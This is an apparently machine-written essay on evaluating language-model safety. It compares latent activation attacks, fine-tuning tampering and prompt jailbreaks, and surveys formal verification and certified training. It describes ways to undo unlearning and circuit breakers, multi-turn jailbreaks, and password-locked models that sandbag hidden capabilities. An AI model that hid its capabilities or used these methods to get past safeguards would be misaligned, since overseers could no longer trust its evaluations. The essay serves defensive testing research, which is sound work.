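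The verdict depends on whether the budget is above or below 4, so reporting the size of the smallest perturbation that breaks the model, here 4, would be more useful. In a real network, the search gives only an upper bound on this size, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation. But the bound lets readers compare models without anyone having to defend a particular budget.

A budget can also be too large. Some tests count any reply without a refusal as a failure. Suppose a request the model should refuse produces a state 5 away from that of a harmless request. An attacker with a budget of 5 can turn the first state into the second. The model will then answer the harmless request, as it should, but the test will record a failure. If the nearest prompt that really is dangerous is 9 away, any budget large enough to reach it from this starting point is also large enough to make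 a good model fail. The tester would have to judge the content of the replies, start from prompts closer to the dangerous one, or do both.

### One perturbation for every prompt

Fort's result creates a problem for tests of a model's knowledge. If the answer to a multiple-choice biology question is C, an attacker who knows this can search for a perturbation that makes the model output C, and will probably find one even if the model has no knowledge of biology. Even a perfect score on a thousand questions would be no evidence of such knowledge if each question had its own perturbation.

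Che and colleagues deal with this by using universal perturbations in all their experiments, so a single δ has to work on any prompt. They did this to be able to attribute a successful attack to the model's own capability rather than to the attack forcing the answers. A universal perturbation that always pushes toward C gets about a quarter of four-option questions right if the correct letters are evenly spread. If accuracy rises well above 25%, the extra correct answers must depend on knowledge stored in the model.

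This works only if the tester scores the attack on questions that played no part in the search. Che and colleagues built their attacks on activations in the biology tests from 64 questions. In Fort's experiments, when one perturbation had to serve n prompts at once, the number of tokens it could dictate for each fell in proportion:

t = κ × a / n

Fort tested this rule with up to eight prompts. If it holds for more, then with κ = 128 and one token under attack, a perturbation shared by 64 questions could still control two tokens for each. That is more than enough to store all 64 answers, so a high score on those questions would again not be evidence that the model knows the answers. The stored answers would not help with new questions, which the model could answer only from real knowledge.

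A universal perturbation finds fewer failures than a separate search on each prompt. It works well when the same internal change produces the bad behaviour on many prompts, as with the single directions that turn refusal off. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal attacks may target the most prominent mechanisms behind a model's bad outputs. Such an attack could easily miss a failure that depends on the details of one prompt. A universal attack is therefore better for testing whether a capability exists, while a separate search on each prompt is better for finding the worst behaviour, provided someone then checks whether the harmful text came from the attack itself.

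### How a tester could justify a budget

Researchers on image classifiers have tied the budget to something they could measure. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, first attacked the images, changing each pixel by an amount too small to notice. They recorded how far these attacks shifted the activations at each layer, and set the budget there in proportion to the average shift:

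εᵢ ∝ mean of ‖hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)‖

where hᵢ is the activation at layer i, x the original image and x′ the attacked one. Their attack on activations could then make changes of about the size that a real attack on the input would cause. Classifiers that had trained against attacked images, and resisted them fairly well, still proved highly vulnerable to these latent attacks. Some of that vulnerability may consist of false alarms, because a perturbation of realistic length can still point in a direction that no change to the image would produce. An average also leaves out the largest shifts. If four attacks shift the activations by 2, 2, 2 and 10, the average is 4.

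Known jailbreaks could be used to set the budget for text, which has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel. To build their defence, Assogba and colleagues took 2,020 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak. They used the features of a sparse autoencoder to compare the activations on the request's words in both versions. A tester could measure the same differences directly in the residual stream and choose a budget that covers, say, 99% of them. The tester could then measure a second family of jailbreaks to check whether the budget also covers attacks that weren't used to set it.

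Such a budget doesn't fully cover even the jailbreaks it was derived from. The comparison requires the request to appear word for word in both prompts, which leaves out jailbreaks that rephrase it. A jailbreak also adds words, and later layers read the activations at those positions too. A perturbation to the bare request can't create new positions. The tester could provide them by padding the request with harmless text about as long as the jailbreak's added words, and letting the attack change the activations there as well.

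A second measurement would show how many other prompts the tests cover. A tester could attack the model from 1,000 prompts, run another 9,000 without any attack, and count how many of the 9,000 produce a last-token state within the attack budget of a state from one of the first 1,000. If only 2% do, a pass gives little evidence about how the model behaves on the rest. Even a high figure would somewhat overstate coverage, because a match at the last token is easier than a match at every position.

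Testing random perturbations of the same length takes little compute and can help show whether the budget is too large. Casper and colleagues included random perturbations in training as a comparison with LAT. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 6 typically has a component of only about 6/64, or 0.09, along any given direction. In the example with the margin, it would change the score by about 0.05, while the worst perturbation of that length lowers it by 3. If random perturbations make a model misbehave, the budget is probably large enough to damage the model in general, and failures under attack provide little evidence of any specific weakness.

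## What a guaranteed over-approximation requires

None of the budgets used on language models comes with a proof that the perturbed states include every state a real prompt can produce. In formal verification, researchers first establish such a guarantee by defining a set of inputs exactly, then calculating at each layer a region that must contain every state those inputs can cause.

Methods like this are sound, meaning that they never approve a network that fails on some input in the set, but they can raise false alarms. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018) presents such a method for image classifiers. The method is guaranteed to detect every adversarial example (an image altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong), but it may also flag some harmless images.

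### A box at every layer

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used to train image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Give every input number a lowest and a highest value. Write the midpoints as μ and half the widths as r.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs.
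3. At an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, apply the function to the lowest and highest values.
4. Continue to the output and check the worst value in the final box.

The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the toy network from the background section, the input set is every x from 0 to 1, so μ and r are both 0.5. The hidden units are h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x. Step 2 gives each a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.5, so the box is the square in which both units lie between 0 and 1. This square contains the whole reachable line, including the real failure at h₁ > 0.9 that the disc around a single state missed. Constructing the square also doesn't require choosing a budget.

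The square also contains the state (1, 1), where h₁ + h₂ = 2. If a sum above 1.5 counts as unsafe, the method can't prove the network safe, even though every real input gives a sum of exactly 1. Adding the constraint h₁ + h₂ = 1 reduces the square to the reachable line and removes the false alarm.

Splitting the input set also works. For x between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. The same bound holds for the other half. Since the network is unsafe only above 1.5, these two boxes are enough to prove it safe. But halving the range of each input produces 1,024 boxes for a network with 10 inputs and about 10³⁰ for one with 100.

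### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Interval bounds are loose because they don't track how values vary together. Convex relaxations keep some of this information by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines. If a ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and on or above the line αx for any α from 0 to 1.

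Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes ReLU(x) − x/2. The true output lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives −0.5 to 1.5. Linear relaxation instead bounds ReLU(x) above by the line (x + 1)/2 and below by the line αx, where α is between 0 and 1. Subtracting x/2 from the upper line leaves exactly 0.5. Subtracting it from the lower line leaves (α − 0.5)x, which can be as low as −0.5 if α is 0 or 1. If α is 0.5, it is always 0, so both bounds are exact.

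The CROWN method sets these slopes by a fixed rule, and a later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slope at every neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) builds on α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024. When the bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem, for example by treating a neuron's positive and negative inputs as separate cases, until it has an answer or runs out of time. Verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

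Memory is the more immediate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Splitting the work between two graphics cards halved the memory per card, but in deeper networks it forced them to use plain intervals for some intermediate bounds. That shifted the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still sound, but a shift of 792 makes them useless for most purposes.

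In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that a large class of methods, which relax one layer at a time, share a common limit on how tight their relaxations can be. They computed this limit on small image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and was trained on attacked images of handwritten digits. A gradient attack made it fail on 15.9% of test images. A fast relaxation could not rule out failure on 71.3%, and the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation could not rule it out on 61.6%. An exact solver, given an hour per image, showed that the true failure rate was between 16.3% and 34.4%. So even the best relaxation raised false alarms on at least 27% of the images.

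Some methods get past this barrier. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) bounds activations jointly, much as the constraint h₁ + h₂ = 1 does in the toy network, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) finds a tighter relaxation for single neurons. Splitting also avoids the barrier but requires more computation.

### Training networks to be easy to verify

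A loose method can also work well on a network trained for it. When Salman and colleagues trained the same small architecture using a relaxation, the best relaxation failed to certify 17.2% of images, close to the true failure rate of 14.5%. This approach, called certified training, in its basic form penalises an upper bound on the worst case, whereas ordinary adversarial training penalises the worst case that an attack finds.

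For years, training with tighter bounds gave worse results, even though tighter bounds should help. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations. The network trained with plain intervals was certifiably correct on 86.8% of images, compared with 70.2% for the one trained with CROWN, a much tighter relaxation. They attribute the difference to gradient descent having trouble improving the tighter bounds, because some jump when a weight changes slightly and others depend on the weights in complicated ways.

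CROWN's lower bound can jump because its fixed rule for slopes sets α = 0 if the negative side of the neuron's range is at least as long as the positive side, and α = 1 otherwise. Suppose the network computes ReLU(x) + x and the highest x is 1. If the lowest x is −1.01, CROWN's lower bound on the output is −1.01, which is exact. If a small change in the weights moves the lowest x to −0.99, the bound drops to −1.98, although the true minimum rises to −0.99.

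*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the problem by smoothing the training loss. But in a benchmark published at a 2025 conference, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, still describe intervals as the most effective approximation for training. Many of the leading methods now combine intervals with gradient attacks during training and leave the proof to a stronger verifier afterwards. The best certified results in the benchmark were:

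| Images | Largest change to each pixel | Ordinary network, unaltered images | Certified network, unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs, 200 classes) | 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

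Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 2/255 is hard to see. Progress on larger changes to CIFAR-10 images has been slow. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32.0% certified accuracy in 2018.

The benchmark also includes networks trained only against gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, one of these classified 72.4% of images correctly under a strong attack, which is better than any certified network in the benchmark. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. With so few images, a true certification rate as high as 26% would be compatible with that result. Still, a network can resist every attack that researchers try without a verifier being able to prove it robust, and a language model after latent adversarial training is in a similar position.

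The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to whether researchers can verify it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's widest network had about a billion weights but only one hidden layer, and they used it to measure memory use. They also completed a proof for a much deeper image classifier, a residual network from the 2024 competition.

### Latent attacks inside a verified region

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) combines a verifier with a latent adversary. At each step of training, the verifier computes a region containing every state the altered images can produce. The adversary then searches that region for states that would make the proof fail, and the network is trained on those states.

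*Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which adopts this procedure, gives the region at a hidden layer as

{ a + Ae : every entry of e lies between −1 and 1 }

where a is the region's centre and the matrix A determines its shape. The search attacks one hidden layer at a time, with the earlier layers frozen.

In the toy network, a is (0.5, 0.5) and A turns a number e into (0.5e, −0.5e). The region is then every state (0.5 + 0.5e, 0.5 − 0.5e), whose two units sum to 1. This is exactly the reachable line, so an adversary restricted to it can't raise the false alarm. In a deeper network, each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative adds some unreachable states to the region.

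On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, the method reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% ordinary accuracy, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best competing method at the time. The guarantee comes from a separate verification after training, because the adversary's search can miss failures. Balunovic and Vechev warn that this verification can take several days for the 10,000 test images.

A later method shows why that last step matters. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) calculate a box partway through the network and run a gradient attack inside it. The box overstates the worst case, but the attack's incomplete search understates it, so the two errors partly cancel. The resulting estimate is good for training but can fall below the true worst case, so they call the method unsound and certify the trained network separately.

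Attacks on language models have the search without the surrounding proof:

| | Balunovic and Vechev | Typical latent attack on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | every image within 2/255 of a known one | the activations from one known prompt |
| Region attacked | calculated from the set of images | a ball whose radius researchers choose by experiment |
| Proof that the region contains every state from a defined input set | yes | no |
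| Search during training | gradient steps, not exhaustive | gradient steps, not exhaustive |
| Check after training | proof over the whole region | more attacks |

The last row is the difference that giving the attack more computing time can't remove. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a gradient attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no way to make a small image classifier misread an "eight", but an exhaustive search of the same range of changes found an image that the classifier read as a "two".

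On unfamiliar inputs, though, the verified image classifiers are no better off than language models. A certified accuracy of 64.4% covers only changes of up to 2/255 per pixel to test images, and a backdoor trigger such as a bright sticker changes pixels by far more. Covering triggers nobody has thought of requires a broad input set. That is feasible for some controllers with a few physical inputs, such as speed or distance, whose ranges engineers can specify. Even there, exact methods can be slow. Salman and colleagues mention a verifier that can take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to a single example for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons.

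### Where verification of transformers stands

Attention makes transformers harder to bound than most image classifiers, because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose that two of these numbers, q and k, each lie between −r and r. A standard upper bound on their product is the plane rq − rk + r². When q and k are both 0, this bound is too high by r², which is 0.01 for r = 0.1 and 100 for r = 10. Loose bounds from earlier layers make r larger, so the error grows quickly, and each attention score adds up many of these products.

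In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) reduce the error by searching for the best mixture of two such surfaces. They tested ten models of one to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. In each task, they looked for the largest region within which they could prove that moving one word's embedding would not change the classification. On six-layer models, the new method verified regions up to 3.6 times as large as the previous best method did. On one of the two datasets, it raised the average time per task for these models from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

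They describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". Their models are smaller than a chat model and also simpler in design. They output a single classification instead of a reply, and most leave out part of the usual normalisation step.

If only one word can change, testing every possible substitution is also a simple alternative to a proof over a region of embeddings. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 30,000 runs of the model give an exact answer for all real one-token changes. This would probably take less than 16 minutes for a small classifier. Bounds become necessary when several tokens can change at once, since five positions already allow about 2 × 10²² combinations.

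Other researchers are trying different mathematics. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) works towards verifying language models using weighted automata, simpler machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and score it. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, which systematically explores the steps a system can take. PCTL is a logic for statements about probability, such as "the chance of reaching a forbidden state within ten steps is below 1%". A guarantee of this kind about the replies to one prompt would not cover other prompts.

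### What a proof about a language model would need

A guarantee requires a formally defined set of inputs. In principle, it is easy to cover every prompt of a given length by allowing each position to hold any vector in the smallest box that contains all the vocabulary's embeddings. But almost all of this box corresponds to no text, and Fort's attacks suggest that the likely result is a false alarm. A narrower set would be more useful, such as one harmful request followed by any ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that set contains 10⁵⁰ prompts, far too many to test one by one, and they include many gibberish jailbreaks. The set excludes role-play, translation and every other attack that changes the request itself.

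The proof also needs a formal definition of failure. For an image classifier, failure means that a wrong label scores higher than the right one, which is a simple comparison of outputs. Nobody has a comparable formula for a harmful reply. A developer could require the model to begin with a refusal, but it might refuse in the first sentence and comply in the second. The developer could instead attach a second network that scores replies for harm and verify the two together. This would prove only that the second network never flags a reply, so it would not rule out harmful replies that the second network misses.

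Long replies are also harder to verify. If the bounds leave two possible tokens at each of 100 positions, the verifier must cover about 10³⁰ replies.

The bounds must stay useful across many layers. If each layer only doubled their width, 32 layers would multiply it by about four billion. Normalisation would stop the growth in a real transformer, but by then the region might include nearly every state that normalisation allows, and we could learn almost nothing from the bounds about the prompts in the set.

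Tighter methods are limited by memory. A 20-token prompt in a model like Llama-3.1-8B takes up 81,920 numbers in the residual stream. To store one linear bound on each of these in terms of every input number, a verifier needs about 6.7 billion coefficients, or 27 gigabytes at four bytes each. For 1,000 tokens, it needs 2,500 times as much. A verifier can work in smaller batches, but that takes longer. Training the model to be easy to verify might help, although on CIFAR-10, such training for pixel changes of just 2/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 percentage points.

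A developer could avoid the proof of cover by checking states while the model runs. The verifier would prove that every state in some region at a late layer leads to safe behaviour, and the software would block any prompt whose state fell outside that region. The proof would involve only the remaining layers, and no one would need to know which prompts reach the region. The developer would still need a formal definition of failure, and the region would have to contain the states of most ordinary prompts, or the software would block too many of them.

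## Whether tampering attacks cover the failures that prompts can reach

Even without a proof that tampering covers every state a prompt can produce, researchers can attack many models with both tampering and prompts and compare the damage. Che and colleagues did this with 74 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their experiments, fine-tuning gave a fairly reliable conservative estimate of the damage prompts could do, but attacks on activations did not.

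### Prompts and tampering on the same models

Che and colleagues made most of these models by unlearning, which means trying to remove knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications. They saved eight versions from each method at different points in training and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They scored the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on which the original Llama gets 70% and guessing gets 25%. The other nine were ready-made chat models. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and one was an "uncensored" model that complies with anything.

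Two of the five prompt attacks use gradients to pick adversarial tokens. A third builds its text from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and a fourth has another language model propose and revise a suffix. The last is a manually written line that introduces the questions as an answer key checked by experts. Of the six tampering attacks, one perturbs the embeddings, one perturbs the activations, and one prunes 15% of the weights. The other three fine-tune the model, one on harmless general text and two on the topic itself. Of those two, one updates all the weights and the other uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

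On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of the two topical fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five known prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then tried a confidential prompt attack that only the co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The confidential attack is the better stand-in for a future jailbreak, and it beat fine-tuning on five models, compared with one for the known attacks combined.

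The kinds of tampering differ greatly. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, reproduces the comparison:

| Tampering attack | Share of prompt attacks beaten | Average strength relative to prompt attacks | Correlation with prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbing embeddings | 54% | 0.99 times | 0.58 |
| Perturbing activations | 72% | 2.94 times | 0.66 |
| Pruning | 20% | 0.17 times | 0.87 |
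| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 51% | 1.72 times | 0.84 |
| Better of two topical fine-tuning attacks | 98% | 8.12 times | −0.16 |

The attack on activations did worse than prompt attacks in more than a quarter of comparisons, so a developer who took its result as an upper limit on what prompts can do would often have been wrong. Pruning would have been a worse upper limit, even though it has the highest correlation in the table. Models that pruning damages slightly more are usually also slightly easier to break with prompts. Topical fine-tuning beats almost every prompt attack, but its success barely helps predict which models prompts can break, because it restores the knowledge in nearly all of them.

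The average strengths need some care, because prompts barely worked on some models. Che and colleagues' results for the most successful version from four of the methods, and for the original model, include examples:

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
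| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

With representation rerouting, tampering added 40 percentage points and prompts added 2, a ratio of 20. With Erasure of Language Memory, tampering added more, 47 points, but the ratio was only about 3.4. A few models on which prompts added only a point or two can therefore raise the average ratio a lot.

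### What the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues tested whether the attacks exploit related weaknesses, because if each exploited a different one, success with one attack would not help predict success with another. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three such scores accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of the 11 attacks on the unlearned models, which they take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. The first component mainly separated the two topical fine-tuning attacks from all the others, which fits the correlation of −0.16.

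The figure was 96% for the nine chat models, but it would be high in any case because nine models can differ along at most eight independent components. The 89% is more impressive, although it describes only the attacks in the study. A twelfth attack could work in a way that none of the three components captures.

Che and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicts the success of the strongest prompt attack on a model from the results of a few other attacks. They tested it on models from an unlearning method that was not used to fit it. The regression explained 77% of the variation with three prompt attacks as predictors, and 82% when the three could include tampering attacks. Both figures are for the best set of three, so some of this gain may come from having more sets to choose from. Five prompt attacks form 10 sets of three, and adding six tampering attacks raises that to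 165. The best of 165 would probably score higher than the best of 10 even if tampering attacks had no predictive value.

Tampering results didn't consistently improve predictions of how well the average prompt attack would do. Che and colleagues found that, for most attacks, tampering success on WMDP-Bio also had little relation to results on a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute.

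### Where fine-tuning fell short

The uncensored model was the only exception to the fine-tuning estimate among the chat models. It already complied with harmful requests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The original Llama in the biology experiment is similar. Nobody had suppressed its knowledge, and the best tampering attack added one point while a prompt added five. Early versions from each unlearning run should resemble the original Llama and may account for some of the exceptions among the 65, though that is a guess.

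Exceptions like these would do little harm in practice, since a developer would see the bad behaviour without any attack. But they suggest that fine-tuning is usually the stronger attack because it is very good at restoring what later training has suppressed. One step of training on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Harmless texts can't have taught the model much about dangerous biology in one step, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

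A more serious exception was Cascade, a proprietary attack by the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. On the chat models, the success of single-turn tampering attacks correlated with Cascade's success but did not generally exceed it. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, but Cascade was the strongest prompt attack in the study, the only one that used several turns, and the one that fine-tuning did not reliably outperform.

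### Hardly any model passed

In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argued that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model, on the grounds that a model which withstands fine-tuning will also withstand prompts. The figure of 64 out of 65 gives this argument little support, because it comes almost entirely from models that did not withstand fine-tuning. Even a test that failed every model would never underestimate a prompt attack, so the figure does not show that a model which passes will withstand prompts.

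Researchers need models that pass a tampering test to learn what passing means. The best versions from seven of the eight methods rose to between 57% and 71% under tampering, and only TAR resisted, at 36%. Prompts also failed against TAR, as Casper would predict, but TAR had lost most of its ability to hold a conversation, and a model that can barely write fluently may resist prompts for that reason alone.

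In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology before training instead of suppressing the knowledge afterwards. The resulting models resist tampering and are still useful. Their strong filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the main training set. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and those trained on filtered data did about as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on everything.

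Earlier defences had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics. O'Brien and colleagues also compared them with models trained to scramble their activations on harmful topics, a method called circuit breaking (listed above as representation rerouting). The filtered models did better on average against adversarial tokens found with gradients. They did worse than the circuit-breaking models when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers, though still better than the unfiltered model. So the models that passed the tampering tests also held up fairly well against prompts that try to draw out stored knowledge.

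O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the activations, at five layers. They fitted one perturbation on 32 questions, with no limit on its size, and tested it on others. The attack failed when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, but it was surprisingly effective when the four options appeared together. They suspect that the perturbation made the model use tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, so a shared perturbation can score well above the 25% expected from guessing without drawing on any biology. Some of the success of latent attacks on multiple-choice tests may therefore be a false alarm.

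### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

The filtered models failed in a way that neither kind of tampering had revealed: they answered questions about biology papers well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

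Anyone who can send text to the model can put documents in the prompt, so this is clearly a missed failure. More fine-tuning steps or a larger perturbation budget would probably not have found it, because both attacks tested whether the model could answer from what it already knew. A prompt can contain a different abstract for each question, but a perturbation shared by all the questions can't supply new answers, and a separate one for each question might just force the right answer, as Fort's experiments suggest. The sensible test here is to put documents in the prompt.

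O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the document could read it without the model's help. That limits the harm from this failure when the answer is in one abstract. The harm could be greater if the model can combine many papers that the user would struggle to understand, but this test didn't measure that ability.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model fixed this weakness for ordinary prompts, because the model then did badly even when the prompt included the abstract. But no model in the study, whatever its defences, withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the abstract. Fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. Only someone who can retrain the model can carry out this attack. A model that withstands two attacks separately may therefore still fail when they are combined.

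### How a search of activations misses a real failure

An attack's budget can be too small to reach a state that a prompt produces easily. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured the distance to such a state in password-locked models, which researchers train to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the locked state sits at −28 along one direction and the unlocked state at +68. As they moved the model from the locked state to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, then rose sharply.

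The threshold is therefore near −28 + 0.61 × 96, or about +31, which is 59 units from the locked state. The password moves the model 96 units, but an attack limited to 30 units along this direction would find almost nothing. Setting the value to zero, a common way to remove a trait, moves it 28 units and recovered only 26% of the hidden accuracy. These numbers don't give a minimum budget, because a search that can use any direction might find a shorter route. But they show that failure can appear suddenly even after much smaller attacks have found none.

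Earlier research had concluded that steering could not unlock models that hide an ability until the prompt contains a particular word. Le and colleagues succeeded by setting an internal value to its unlocked level instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Across eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. The earlier attempts had failed because of the attack method, and a tester who relied on them would have cleared models that one word could unlock.

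Editing five well-chosen layers recovered 22 to 45 percentage points more than editing random ones. Editing every layer in the range recovered up to 55 points less than editing the chosen five, because so many changes disrupt the rest of the computation. A direction that worked for one way of hiding ability failed for others. Training with passwords and instructing the model to answer badly produced nearly perpendicular directions.

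Le and colleagues had a few examples of the model in its unlocked state, which a safety tester usually doesn't have. Their method failed on models with circuit breaking, where later layers scramble the activations again after each edit.

### The wrong words and the wrong turn

Che and colleagues attacked activations only at layer 5, and only at the words of one fixed introductory sentence. They did not attack the positions that a jailbreak's added words would create. The 72% in the table therefore comes from one rather restricted attack, and a latent attack on more layers and positions might have done better.

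Prompts also affect tokens unevenly. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treated prompt instructions as a kind of steering and found that they cause strong changes at some tokens and barely any at others. Popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. If a prompt shifts the activations by 20 at one position and by 1 at nine others, the average shift is 2.9. A budget of 6 at each position is more than twice that average, but it still rules out the shift of 20, which may matter most.

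Steering in fewer places may be part of the remedy. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proposes steering only over a short span starting at the prompt's last token, which could preserve the effect on behaviour while interfering less with the model's other abilities. A safety tester could do the same to avoid damaging the model so much that its failures are uninformative.

An attack on a model's internals isn't necessarily stronger than a prompt, even though it requires more access. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompting with steering as ways to control personality, sentiment and features of language. Prompting did better overall, and steering matched it only when the target was very general. These comparisons used fixed steering vectors and harmless goals, so they may understate what an attacker could do by searching for the worst perturbation.

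Tampering attacks on single requests can also miss failures that build up over a conversation. By the tenth turn, the model is reading nine of its own earlier replies, and each may have gone a little further than the last. A tester who perturbs a single fresh request starts far from that state. This may be part of why Cascade was competitive with single-turn tampering, though Che and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Testers could start their latent attacks from the later turns of recorded conversations, including ones in which an attacker was making progress.

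### Weak searches and larger models

A pass may also mean only that the tester didn't try hard enough. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to rule this out by running 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the version of one Qwen model rated most harmful had dropped from 59% to 18% on the general test, so it would have been of little use to a criminal.

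Their work on defences shows most clearly how much the strength of an attack matters. The Booster defence cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weak fine-tuning attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Against the full attack, no configuration of Booster or another defence brought the score below 0.82, so testing with only the weak attack would have made Booster look much more effective than it was.

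Each of the 21 models reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. The embedding attack, the only one in the set that doesn't change the weights, was comparatively weak against models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Testers who relied on it would have thought those models much safer than fine-tuning showed them to be.

The undefended models of that size all scored between 0.86 and 0.90 after fine-tuning, though some may be far easier to jailbreak than others. A score of 0.9 out of 1 is probably a correct upper limit on what prompts could do, but scores this similar don't help a developer choose which model to release.

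Larger models were no harder to tamper with. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. Hossain and colleagues call these runs preliminary. They did not attack the models with prompts, so the results don't show whether the fine-tuning estimate stays above the best prompt attack's score as models grow. Che and colleagues' comparison covers only one model family at one size, and they caution that other models may behave differently.

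### An experiment that could measure coverage

Tampering attacks are hard to compare with prompt attacks because prompt attacks also miss failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, repeats security researcher Nicholas Carlini's observation that adversarial text is so hard to search for that it is unclear how anyone would check that a model resists all of it.

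Planting failures with known triggers avoids this problem. One team would first fix the tampering test, including which layers and positions it can alter, how large the changes can be, and how much computing it can use. A second team would then build models with different kinds of failure. Some would respond to a password, some would misuse a document in the prompt, and some would fail only after many turns. Other models would have no planted failure, to measure how often the test raises a false alarm. The first team would commit to its verdicts before learning any of the triggers.

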